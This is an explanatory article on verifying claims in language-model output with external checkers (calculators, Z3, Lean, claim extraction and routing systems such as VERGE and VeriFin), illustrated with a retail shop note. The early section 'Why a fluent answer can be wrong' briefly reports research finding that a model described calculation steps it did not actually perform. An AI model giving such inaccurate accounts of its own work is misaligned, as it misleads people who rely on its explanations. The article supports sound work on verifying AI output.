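# Checking AI-generated numerical, logical and causal claims with external formal tools

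## What an external checker does with a model's claim

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment. People use them for reports, analyses and advice. Long before language models existed, software could test some of the kinds of statements these texts contain, such as whether a sum is correct or whether a conclusion follows from its premises (the statements taken as given). Formal checking extracts such statements from a model's output and passes them to a program that decides by fixed rules whether they hold. A statement that can be true or false on its own is called a *claim*, and the outside program, such as a calculator or a statistical test, is called a *checker*.

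Suppose a retail chain asks a model for a short note on one of its shops, and the note makes four claims:

- (a) Monthly sales rose from 480 to 552, up 15 percent.
- (b) Shops selling over 500 get a bonus, so this shop gets it.
- (c) The advertising campaign caused the rise.
- (d) The difference from other shops is significant, t(28) = 2.20, p = .01.

Claim (a) needs a calculator, which recomputes the percentage from the two sales figures as given. Claim (b) is a deduction and needs a logic solver, with the bonus rule and the sales figure as premises. Claim (c) needs a causal-inference procedure, which uses data and a causal graph (a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects) to determine whether the size of the effect can be estimated from the data and, if so, estimates it. Claim (d) reports a t-test, a standard comparison of averages. The 28 reflects how many shops were compared,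 and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were involved. A statistics program can recompute p from the other two numbers or, given the sales data, rerun the whole test.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

All four claims read equally well, but a model that writes "up 15 percent" may not have done the division. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 internally. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, another determined the last digit, and together they produced 95. Yet the model said it had used the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. When given a harder task, finding the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Written working is therefore weak evidence that the model followed those steps.

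The resulting errors can be hard to spot. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications to do without tools. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4 percent right, and its wrong products were off by only 1.1 percent on average. Larger models do much better on short numbers, but in *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that the leading models of 2025 became much less accurate at plain addition as the numbers grew towards 100 digits. Most of their mistakes came from misaligned columns or wrong carries. Few shop notes contain twenty-digit numbers, and commercial systems now often pass larger sums to a tool. This helps a great deal, but a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code still gave some wrong totals because it skipped the tool or miscopied the result.

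Models also make errors in deduction. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, found GPT-4 reversing a rule. Holders of a certain student visa need to apply for permission to work, and Mike needs to apply, so the model concluded that Mike holds that visa. Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SymStep*, show a solution to a small logic puzzle that correctly works out that Adam is the engineer but lists him as the teacher in its last line. Each sentence is clear and grammatical, and a reader who skims to the end will miss the contradiction.

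### What a second model adds

The simplest remedy is to ask another model whether the note is right, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91 to 93 percent of the time. But although the three models come from different companies, they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Here ρ was 0.56, so the three models provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

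Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to claim (b). Nine models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. "Wrong" is a little strong for some of these items, because they are ambiguous or because a human majority is not a logical proof. Even so, unanimity did not guarantee a correct answer, since the models were right 90.9 percent of the time when all nine agreed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* describes the simplest form of the mechanism, in which a judge marks a mistake as correct because it would have made the same one.

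A second model thus gives a second opinion, sometimes a well-informed one. A checker's verdict follows only from the formula and the checker's rules, whatever the surrounding text says. Some solvers also return a certificate, a record that another program can verify, so no one has to trust the solver or the model (Huang and Deng, 2026, *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*). Unlike a model judge, which can comment on any sentence in the shop note, a checker can only assess a claim that someone has put into its language.

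### The five steps

Huang and Deng divide the exchange between a model and a solver into formalizing the question, deciding it and narrating the result. They start with a question that is ready to be translated. Running text such as the shop note needs two more steps before it can be translated.

| Step | What happens | What performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The separate claims come out of the running text | Usually a language model |
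| Routing | Each claim goes to a suitable checker, or to none | A language model or hand-written rules |
| Formalization | The claim and its premises go into the checker's language | Usually a language model |
| Decision | The checker applies its rules and returns a verdict | A fixed program |
| Reporting | The verdict reaches the reader in ordinary words | A language model or a fixed template |

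Formalizing claim (b) might produce two premises, "for every shop, if sales exceed 500, the shop gets a bonus" and "this shop's sales are 552", and one statement to test, "this shop gets a bonus". The solver then works only on those three formulas, not on the note.

So the guarantee covers one step in five. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The model wrote that 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 loaves were left. A calculator would pass that subtraction because it is correct, but the model should have added the returned loaves, which gives 74. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that the program that runs code will faithfully execute a wrong formulation.

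Designers can reduce the model's share of the work. In SymStep, the model must state one claim at a time in a fixed pattern of entity, attribute and value. Simple text matching can read this pattern, so no model has to translate it afterwards. The pattern suits puzzles but would suit very little of the shop note. *LogicTrack* (2026) leaves translation to a model but requires each reasoning step to have a context, an explanation and a conclusion. The system sends malformed translations back for another attempt and logs every outcome. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used fixed rules to report simple verdicts, such as turning "entailment" into "true", and a model to report results that need more explanation, though the model can garble a correct verdict.

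### SMT solvers and proof assistants

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A SAT solver does this for formulas built from true-or-false variables; an SMT solver such as Microsoft's Z3 also handles numbers, lists, strings and more. Given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, an example from *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Z3 finds x = 2 and y = 1. Given x = y + 1 and y = x + 1, it reports that no values satisfy both equations. To test a deduction, one gives the solver the premises and the opposite of the claim. If these cannot all be true together, the claim is true whenever the premises are, which means the premises *entail* it. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Charlie was born in 2005 and a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The claim that Charlie is at most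 18 in 2023 passes, since no age above 18 fits the premises. The claim that Charlie is at most 15 does not pass, because an age of 17 also fits them. The paper calls this second claim a contradiction, but the premises leave it open, since an age of 14 would satisfy both the premises and the claim. On hard formulas the solver may run out of time and return no answer.

To use a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows its rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the proof writes the numbers as 2j and 2k and rearranges their sum into 2(j + k). Once the kernel accepts this, the result holds for all even numbers, which testing cases on a calculator could not establish. Because the kernel checks every step, the person or model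 that wrote the proof does not need to be reliable. If the kernel rejects a proof, the statement may still be true. The kernel also does not check whether the formal statement matches the sentence that someone meant to prove, which is why *Beyond LLM Judge (2026)* adds separate checks for that.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker is *sound* if no false statement passes it and *complete* if every true statement passes it. In deduction, "true" means true given the premises, so a sound solver will reason correctly from the bonus rule in the shop note even if that rule is out of date. Each property is easy to get alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete.

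The checker in SymStep shows how soundness can fail, because it rejects a claim only if the claim conflicts with what it has already accepted. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each own a different pet (a cat, a dog or a fish), Alice does not own the dog, and the remaining clues together imply that she owns the fish. If a model guesses early on that Alice owns the cat, the checker accepts the claim because nothing accepted so far rules it out. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their program guarantees that claims are consistent with one another but leaves it to the model to ground them in the clues.

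An example from Olausson and colleagues shows a failure of completeness. When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge; Harry read the book *Walden*; so Harry gains knowledge. Any reader would accept this argument, but the theorem prover returned "Uncertain" because the translation never stated that Harry is a person. That result was correct for the formulas the prover received, but the formalization step made the chain as a whole incomplete. Formalization can also make the chain unsound, because a sound solver will pass a false claim if the translation turns it into a different, true one.

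### Finding an answer and testing a claim

The practice began with systems that used outside programs to find answers. In November 2022, two groups independently had models write short Python programs for a computer to run, instead of doing the calculations themselves. Gao and colleagues called their method program-aided language models, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) presented theirs in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, OpenAI's Codex model scored 65.6 percent with ordinary step-by-step answers and 72.0 percent with the program-aided method. When the researchers put larger numbers in the questions, the step-by-step score fell to 23.1 percent, while the program-aided score fell only to 61.2 percent.

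In 2023, three systems used external tools for deduction. Logic-LM translated each problem for a solver suited to its type. SatLM had the model state only the constraints and left the planning and solving to the Z3 solver. LINC sampled ten translations of each problem, ran them through a theorem prover and took the majority result. With GPT-4, it reached 98.3 percent accuracy on ProofWriter, a test made of artificial rules and facts. Models without solvers have since caught up on such tests. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that solvers typically added less than one percentage point for strong models on standard benchmarks. On harder synthetic problems needing 14 to 17 steps, solver-aided systems kept 76.7 percent of their accuracy, compared with 62.2 percent for unaided models.

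An early comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests that testing a claim a model has already made is harder than having the model write a program. They had Codex write out its reasoning in prose, then used a calculator to correct the arithmetic. This raised the GSM8K score from 63.1 to 65.4 percent, compared with 71.6 percent when Codex wrote a program from the start. They attributed the small gain to rigid processing of the finished text, which missed many of the calculations.

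To find the answer for claim (a), code would compute the percentage and the model would copy it into the note. To test the claim, a program has to locate the 15 percent already in the note, work out which two numbers it compares, and recompute it. VeriCoT tests reasoning that a model has already written. Testing takes more steps, each with its own errors, but it works on text from any model, including one that had a calculator and did not use it.

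## Picking out the claims and choosing a checker for each

The shop note was already divided into four lettered claims, but ordinary answers mix figures with advice, opinion and phrases that depend on an earlier sentence. A program has to find the testable statements before any checker can run. Most methods for finding them come from fact-checking, where the next step is a web search, and some of their design choices suit a search but cause problems for a solver.

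### From sentences to claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that illustrates the usual steps. Claimify runs three language-model prompts in turn on each sentence of an answer.

Claimify's first prompt has a model read a sentence with its neighbours and decide whether it states anything that evidence could show to be true or false. If only part of the sentence does, the model rewrites it to keep that part. For example, it removes "mind blowing" from a sentence about a neutron star's "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, but keeps the figure. It discards advice, opinion and speculation. Because the model's judgement varies from run to run, Claimify runs the prompt three times and continues only if at least two runs find something testable.

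The next prompt deals with ambiguity. "They will update the policy next year" leaves open who, which policy and which year. Grammar can also allow two readings. "AI has advanced energy and farming at companies A and B" may mean that it advanced both at each company, or energy at one and farming at the other. The model settles on a reading only if people who saw the context would probably agree on it. Otherwise Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that is clear. This loses some good claims, but it keeps a checker from giving a firm verdict on a guessed meaning.

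The last prompt tells the model to split the sentence into separate claims and restore the context each one needs. The model puts the words it infers from context in square brackets so that readers can identify them, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

### How well Claimify extracts

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, in which human annotators had marked the sentences that contain a factual claim. They compared it with three other extraction methods, VeriScore, DnD and SAFE, and ran all four on GPT-4o. Claims extracted by Claimify followed from the source text 99.0 percent of the time, compared with 99.2 percent for VeriScore and 89.1 percent for DnD.

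They also broke each sentence into details and counted how many of the testable ones appeared in the extracted claims. Claimify captured 87.6 percent and VeriScore 56.1 percent. DnD captured the most, 92.2 percent, but it also included most of the untestable material. The count excluded sentences that Claimify had discarded as ambiguous, so Claimify's share of the testable details in a whole answer would be lower.

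Their most useful test checks whether missing context changes the verdict. Suppose a text reports that John Smith defended government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might find that Smith opposes regulation in health care and lead to the verdict "false", although that evidence doesn't conflict with the original sentence. In the test, a model wrote a fuller version of each claim with all the available context. A search then gathered evidence for each version separately, and a model judged whether the evidence supported each.

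With Google as the search engine, the short and full versions of Claimify's claims received opposite verdicts in 11.5 percent of cases. In another 7.9 percent, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. For example, a page about a building architect called Miller could confirm "Miller has been described as an architect" when the text meant the architect of an immigration policy. The remaining 80.6 percent were acceptable, compared with about 78 percent for the other three methods. Noise in the search or the judging may have caused some of the opposite verdicts, but the small gap between methods suggests that careful prompting had not solved the problem.

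### Errors in extraction

*VETSCORE*, by Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), describes a system that splits answers to veterinary questions into claims and tests each claim against the excerpts the answer cites. The system also rates from 1 to 5 how much harm a wrong claim could do, and gives harmful claims more weight in the final score. The team checked by hand how the system split 120 segments, most of them about a sentence long, and found problems in 11, or 9 percent. Five splits changed the meaning, three left claims that needed further splitting, two left a reference unresolved and one produced empty claims.

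Kartáč and colleagues call these problems mostly minor because correcting the 11 splits changed their scores by only 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But that score is a weighted average over several claims, which reduces the effect of any single error. A solver's verdict isn't averaged, so one lost condition can turn a refusal into a pass. Longer texts are also more likely to contain an error. At this rate, if errors were independent, about six in ten ten-segment answers would contain at least one bad split.

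An extractor can leave out what a formal tool needs to test. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a poor extractor might keep only that the flag has numerous stars and stripes, which gives a program no number to test. Claimify's instructions treat closing summaries, and interpretations that begin with words such as "This implies", as containing nothing to verify. Skipping them matters little for fact-checking, because the underlying facts appear earlier in the text, but it matters more for logic, because the conclusion is often the claim most worth testing with a solver.

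Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove a condition. One veterinary answer stated that old age combined with a brain lesion signals a higher risk of early death. The split produced one claim about the combination, one about age alone and one about the lesion alone. In symbols, it added "A implies R" and "B implies R" to "A and B together imply R", and the added claims are much stronger. Another answer recommended continuous antibiotic infusion for dogs with sepsis when it is hard to reach the target with intermittent doses. The split put the recommendation and its condition in separate claims, so the recommendation became unconditional. Kartáč and colleagues marked this split as faulty only because two other claims in it were empty, so they may have accepted detached conditions elsewhere.

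An extractor can leave a pronoun or other reference unresolved. One extracted claim was about using a sedative "in this scenario" but left out that the patient was a pregnant dog awaiting a caesarean. An extractor can also resolve a reference wrongly, which is harder to notice. In a source text from the Claimify study, "These technologies" meant digital health tools such as telemedicine, but one extracted claim applied the phrase to a whole list that included brain mapping and smart pills. *TriQua* (2026) fails a claim for an unresolved reference only if the source text makes the reference clear. If the source is just as vague, the extractor is not at fault, though a checker still cannot use the claim.

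**Removing a hedge changes the claim.** Suppose a note says sales rose "about 15 percent", from 480 to 550. The increase is 14.6 percent, so the sentence is fair, but without "about" it would fail a check with a calculator. Dropping "may" from "the campaign may have raised sales" creates a causal claim that the writer never made. Claimify avoids this by discarding speculative sentences with "could", so it never tests them.

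**Splitting an answer into separate claims can lose the reasoning that connects them.** One answer reported that dogs not given antibiotics went home after a median of one day and improved on fluids, and concluded that supportive care is enough in most cases. The split kept both findings and the conclusion but dropped the inference from the findings to the conclusion. All three claims could be true even if the findings were poor evidence for the conclusion.

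### Fine splitting against context

Small claims are easier to test, but each split removes some context. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, and then further, down to "California exists". Partly for this reason, they did not score methods on how finely they split claims.

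Leaving the text whole also causes problems. When Kartáč and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash score each segment in a single step, its scores had a correlation of 0.46 with veterinary experts' scores. Splitting each segment into claims and rating each claim raised the correlation to 0.76.

Splitting claims rigidly can greatly reduce accuracy. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small open models divide each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part. On FEVER, a test of short factual claims, the accuracy of Gemma2-9B fell from 88.7 to 61.1 percent. One danger is that a different document supports each part although no single event fits them all. Their remedy keeps the parts but adds a check of the evidence against the full claim, which raised accuracy to 78.7 percent. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset in which splitting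 had made results worse, this step recovered 53.2 percent of the loss.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, try to prevent the loss instead. Before splitting a sentence, their model must list the relations in it, such as cause, order in time, attribution and negation, and the claims must then preserve them. It produced 8.14 claims per input on average and scored 71.75 out of 100 on verification. A method that produced 22.92 claims scored 65.51, and one that produced 1.66 scored about 65.9. The systems also differ in their models and training, so the comparison only suggests that a moderate number of claims works best. A list of relations would also help when using a solver, since words such as "because" and "so" show which claims are premises and which is the conclusion.

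### VERGE: a solver for some claims, model judges for the rest

Once the claims can stand alone, each needs a checker. *SymbolLKG* (2026) notes that most systems assign one solver to an entire dataset. That works for a collection of logic puzzles but not for a note that contains a percentage, a rule and a causal claim. A router has to decide whether any formal checker suits each claim and, if so, which one.

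*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether a claim suits formal checking. In this system, a model answers a question from a set of premises, splits its answer into claims and sorts them into six types. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to the solver Z3, and commonsense, vague and probabilistic claims go to a vote among five model judges. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar division when testing whether an answer follows its instructions. A model writes Python code to check some requirements and yes-or-no questions for a model judge to check others.

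For each claim on the formal path, the model writes three formulas. Z3 then compares them in pairs by looking for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the two are equivalent, even if they are written differently, as with "if P then Q" and "not P, or Q". VERGE proceeds if at least two of the three are equivalent. This filters out random mistakes, but all three formulas can share the same misreading of the claim.

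Z3 then tests the claim against the premises and labels it entailed, contradictory, possible (the premises leave it open) or unknown (Z3 timed out or hit an error). VERGE gives an entailed claim 1.0 points, a claim that the judges support 0.9, a possible claim 0.7 and a contradictory claim 0. It averages the points, lowers the average if they vary widely, and accepts the answer if the result is at least 0.75 and the claims are consistent with one another. An answer can therefore score 0.9 on the judges' votes alone. VERGE can also accept an answer that contains an unproven deduction, since three entailed claims and one possible claim would score about 0.8.

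When claims conflict, VERGE looks for a *minimal correction subset*: a set of claims whose removal restores consistency, and from which no claim can return without bringing a conflict back. Ideally this would be the smallest such set, but finding that can mean trying every combination, over a million for 20 claims. VERGE takes a shortcut. It starts with the claim it is most confident in and adds the others one by one, setting aside any that conflict with those already kept. Suppose an answer contains these claims:

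- The shop sold 552 units.
- The shop sold fewer than 500 units.
- The shop sold fewer than 520 units.

If VERGE gives the figure of 552 the highest confidence, it keeps that claim and sets aside the other two, although removing the 552 alone would also restore consistency. The model then receives the conflicting claims and rewrites its answer. In the main tests, this repeats for up to three rounds.

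Singh and colleagues ran the system with the model GPT-OSS-120B on six sets of reasoning questions. They also ran two other versions, one that sent every claim to the solver and one that sent every claim to the judges. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Test | With routing | Solver only | Judges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic in everyday language) | 84.7 | 81.6 | 80.8 |
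| ProofWriter (artificial rules and facts) | 89.9 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| ZebraLogic (grid puzzles) | 91.0 | 90.9 | 70.2 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 91.7 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BBEH (mixed hard reasoning) | 58.9 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 30.5 | 15.2 | 13.2 |

Routing made almost no difference on grid puzzles, where nearly everything is formal, but doubled the score on the expert questions, which rely heavily on knowledge that isn't written down as premises. Without the correction subsets, the AR-LSAT score fell from 91.7 to 83.0 percent. On ProofWriter, however, an older method that turns the whole problem into one program reached 98.4 percent, so splitting and routing can be a disadvantage when a text is formal throughout. All these figures are for final answers after rewriting and do not show how often the verdict on a single claim was right.

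### Choosing among solvers

Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, take up the other decision, which solver to use. Their system, presented at the EACL conference, chooses among four:

- Pyke, which applies if-then rules to known facts.
- Prover9, which proves statements containing "all" and "some".
- MiniZinc, which finds arrangements that satisfy a set of constraints.
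- Z3, the SMT solver that VERGE also uses.

The models were better at choosing a solver than at writing valid formulas for it. GPT-4o chose the expected solver for 98.0 percent of problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 99.3 percent. With GPT-4o, the whole system answered 92.1 percent of problems correctly, compared with 29.0 percent when it picked solvers at random. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it answered only 73.4 percent correctly, because that model more often wrote formulas that the solvers could not read. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, chose the expected solver 97.7 percent of the time but answered only 12.6 percent of problems before extra training.

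Routing is probably harder on ordinary text than in this test. Xu and colleagues route whole problems from five datasets, each of which they had matched to one solver, so a model can choose the solver from the problem's style. Every problem also suits some solver, whereas many sentences in an ordinary answer suit none. Short texts may be harder to route as well. The system misidentified more ordering puzzles with three objects than with seven, which the researchers attribute to fewer cues in the wording, and a single extracted claim is even shorter than those puzzles.

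### Two ways to misroute a claim

A router can wrongly send a vague claim to a logic solver. To formalize "Many people attended", a model has to invent a threshold, perhaps 100, and the solver then gives an exact verdict on a number that no one stated. A true commonsense claim can also fail because an obvious premise is missing, as the claim about Harry and *Walden* did. The halved score on the expert questions shows how much harm this can do.

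The opposite error is sending a checkable claim to the model judges. This is easier to miss because the judges return a plausible verdict and nothing shows that the claim could have been checked formally. VERGE deliberately sends claims to the judges when a formula contains a syntax error or the solver runs out of time. This keeps the system running, but the judges may then approve a claim whose translation failed. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, only about 30 percent of formulas were valid, so the judges would have had to decide many claims meant for the solver.

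Singh and colleagues tested their router on 54 claims, including traps such as "The team gave 110% effort", which contains a number but no arithmetic. It sorted 94 percent correctly and sent only one of the 32 claims meant for the judges to the solver. They describe this as a safe way to fail. Their percentages imply that two of the 22 claims meant for the solver went to the judges, and those errors would matter more to a user who wants proofs. With so few claims tested, both error rates are only rough estimates.

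### Extracting and routing the shop note

The note needs more work than its four letters suggest. Claim (a) contains two sales figures and a calculation based on them. Claim (b) uses "it" for the bonus, leaves out the step that this shop sold over 500, and does not state whether the limit applies per month. "The rise" in (c) makes sense only with (a), and (d) does not state what differs from the other shops. If the limit is monthly and (d) is about sales, extraction and routing might produce this:

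| Claim after extraction | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| (a) An increase from 480 to 552 is 15 percent. | Calculator |
| (b) The bonus rule [for monthly sales over 500] and this shop's sales of 552 together entail that it gets a bonus. | Logic solver |
| (c) The advertising campaign caused this shop's monthly sales to rise from 480 to 552. | Causal-inference procedure |
| (d) For the difference in [monthly sales] between this shop and others, t = 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = .01. | Statistics program |

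Checking the sales figures and the bonus rule requires the company's records, since no calculation can establish them. The claims in the table also need more kinds of checker than VERGE has. VERGE classifies causal statements as commonsense, so it would send (c) to the model judges. It would probably send (d) there too, because its whole-number arithmetic cannot compute a p-value.

Claim (b) depends on the word "so". Without it, an extractor might list three separate facts: shops selling over 500 get a bonus, this shop sold 552, and this shop gets a bonus. If the note had given the limit as 600, a program that looked only for contradictions would still find none, because the rule does not exclude bonuses for other shops, and a manager might have granted one. If the extractor keeps "so", the solver has to test whether the rule and the sales figure entail the bonus, and with a limit of 600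 they do not.

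## Checking calculations and reported figures

A program that takes its numbers from a claim can only test whether those numbers agree with one another. This is true of claims (a) and (d) in the shop note, which look like the easiest to test because each contains the numbers that a program needs.

### Operands, operation, and unit or period

A numerical claim depends on three things. The *operands* are the numbers in the calculation, here 480 and 552. The *operation* is what the writer does with them, here a percentage change. The *unit and period* determine what the numbers measure, such as items or dollars, over a month or a quarter.

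For claim (a), a calculator computes 552 / 480 = 1.15, a rise of 15 percent, and the claim passes. But if the shop's ledger shows 498 for the earlier month, the true rise is 552 / 498 − 1, or 10.8 percent. The claim still passes, because the calculation uses the 480 from the note.

Errors in the period go undetected in the same way. Some retailers divide each quarter into "months" of four, four and five weeks. If the 480 covers four weeks and the 552 covers five, average weekly sales fell 8 percent, from 120 to 110.4.

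Repeating a calculation only partly checks whether the writer used the right operation. A writer who divides the increase by the later figure gets 72 / 552, or 13 percent, and a program that repeats this division will get the same result. To catch the mistake, the program needs a separate rule that a percentage rise is a share of the earlier figure. The bakery example, where the model subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them, had the same problem.

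Giving a model a calculator while it writes does not ensure it picks the right numbers, and it can make answers worse. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models school word problems, most of them with distracting text added. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7 percent by reasoning in words but only 76.6 percent with a calculator. The researchers separated the causes by replacing the calculator with a dummy tool. Real calculator results raised accuracy by 27.8 percentage points, but the procedure for calling a tool lowered it by 37.9 points and the required format by another 4.0. The gap was no smaller on problems without distracting text. All three models are small or fairly old, so newer ones may lose less accuracy.

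### VeriFin: operands from the company's filing

A stronger check takes the input numbers from a source other than the claim. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) does this for US company accounts. Companies file these accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each number with its accounting concept, period and unit, so a program can look up a figure without interpreting a sentence.

One of their questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal year 2025. The researchers hide the total, so a model has to calculate it from other lines in the accounts. VeriFin then tests the model's answer in four steps.

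1. **Planning.** A language model reads the question and excerpts from the filing. It writes a plan that names the metric (total operating expenses), the period (fiscal 2025), the unit (millions of dollars), the operands (research and development; selling, general and administrative costs) and the formula (their sum). The answer under test has no influence on this plan.
2. **Confirming the formula.** The formula must come from the question, from the sums that the company declares in its filing, from a registry of standard financial definitions, or from a definition in the filing's text. If none of these supplies a complete and unambiguous formula, VeriFin gives no verdict.
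3. **Finding the operands.** Fixed rules match each operand to a labelled number with the right concept, period and unit. VeriFin uses the filed value even if the planning model copied a different one. Here it finds 34,550 and 27,601.
4. **Testing the answer.** VeriFin accepts the answer if Z3 finds that it satisfies all the constraints.

If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the operands, *v* is the correct total and *a* is the model's answer, the constraints are:

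- *x*₁ = 34,550
- *x*₂ = 27,601
- *v* = *x*₁ + *x*₂
- |*v* − *a*| ≤ 0.5

The tolerance of 0.5 allows for rounding. It is half a unit in the last digit the filing reports, so the tolerance for a percentage with one decimal would be 0.05 percentage points.

Suppose the model answers 57,467, which is the correct total for 2024. A calculator would confirm that the two 2024 figures add up to it, but VeriFin gets 62,151 from the 2025 figures, finds a difference of 4,684, and rejects the answer. Z3 also identifies which constraints conflict, so a reader can trace the rejection to particular numbers in the filing. For a sum this simple, a calculator could replace Z3, and most of the protection comes from looking up the figures independently.

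### How well VeriFin works

Hall and colleagues tested answers from six models on three sets of questions. They built the largest set, XBRLFiling, from the annual reports of 28 companies. It has 600 questions about 15 metrics. The table shows the outcomes for four of the models' answers on this set. Each row omits the few answers on which VeriFin gave no verdict.

| Model that answered | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted |
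|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 73 | 482 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 231 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 92 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 3 | 0 |

VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong, on this set or the other two. On the answers from Qwen3-30B, a model judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 correct ones, while VeriFin accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones.

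The rejections are much less reliable. VeriFin caught all three of GPT-5.5's mistakes but also rejected 37 of its correct answers. A user who saw one of those 40 rejections should therefore have trusted the model's answer. In some of the cases that Hall and colleagues examined, VeriFin had set up the wrong problem. For example, it compared a correct 2025 answer with figures for 2026. A faulty plan usually produces a number that matches neither the right answer nor a wrong one, which may explain why most of VeriFin's errors are rejections of correct answers. A wrong answer could still pass if the planner and the answering model misread the question in the same way.

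XBRLFiling also suits VeriFin unusually well, because its questions come from the same declared sums that VeriFin uses to find formulas. The other two sets, FinanceBench and TAT-DQA, use questions written by other researchers. VeriFin gave no verdict on GPT-5.5's answers to 20 of the 67 FinanceBench questions and 80 of the 403 TAT-DQA questions. Often the filing contained the necessary figures, but VeriFin could not connect them to the concepts in the question. The perfect record is also weaker evidence where VeriFin accepted few answers. It accepted only ten from Qwen2.5-7B on FinanceBench, so the true share of accepted answers that are correct could plausibly be as low as 69 percent.

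### Testing claims against a table with generated code

Most spreadsheets have no XBRL labels, and many claims about them describe a pattern across rows, such as "most shops met their target". A language model can write a short program to test such claims against the table.

In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied claims with words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most", each of which has a definite test. For example, if R is the set of shops and S is the set of things that met their target, then "most R are S" is true when more than half of the members of R are also in S. With 15 shops, at least eight must have met their target.

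GPT-5.5 generated 100 fictional tables of 15 rows each. Four open models then wrote up to 20 claims about each table, and each model also wrote a Python function to test every claim. At this stage the model was given the column names but not the cell values, so it could not fit the code to a predetermined result.

The team then judged the claims for 30 tables per model by hand. The programs agreed with the human verdicts 91.2 percent of the time, with rates ranging from 79.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.5 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the program had marked a true claim as false. The team's percentages imply that about 28 percent of the programs' "false" verdicts were wrong, compared with about 2 percent of their "true" verdicts.

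Some programs treated "most" as "all", so they judged a claim false because of a single exception. Others rejected "X or Y" because one half was false. In at least eight cases, the program found no rows that contradicted the claim but still returned "false". These were errors in translating claims into programs. The same model wrote both the claim and its test, so a misunderstanding could also affect both.

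*MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) uses a vote to guard against bad code. The benchmark asks models to write business reports from 185 real tables, which average 285 rows. For each numerical claim in a report, a model writes a question whose answer should be the claimed value. Three models then each write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and run it on the table. The claim passes if at least two of the three agree within 1 percent.

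Like VERGE's comparison of three formulas, this vote filters out a mistake by one model but not a misreading the models share, such as using the same wrong period. The tolerance also matters. For a sales total of 552,000, a 1 percent margin allows an error of 5,520, whereas VeriFin's rule would allow 500 if the accounts were rounded to the nearest thousand. Lin and Tang allow a difference of two percentage points when comparing percentages in the text with a chart, so a report could describe 5 percent growth as 7 percent and still pass.

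Lin and Tang also examined 200 reports by hand and found invented numbers in 38.5 percent of them. Many looked plausible but were ten times too large or too small, or came from the wrong column. A calculator would not reveal either kind of error if the rest of the sentence used the same wrong number.

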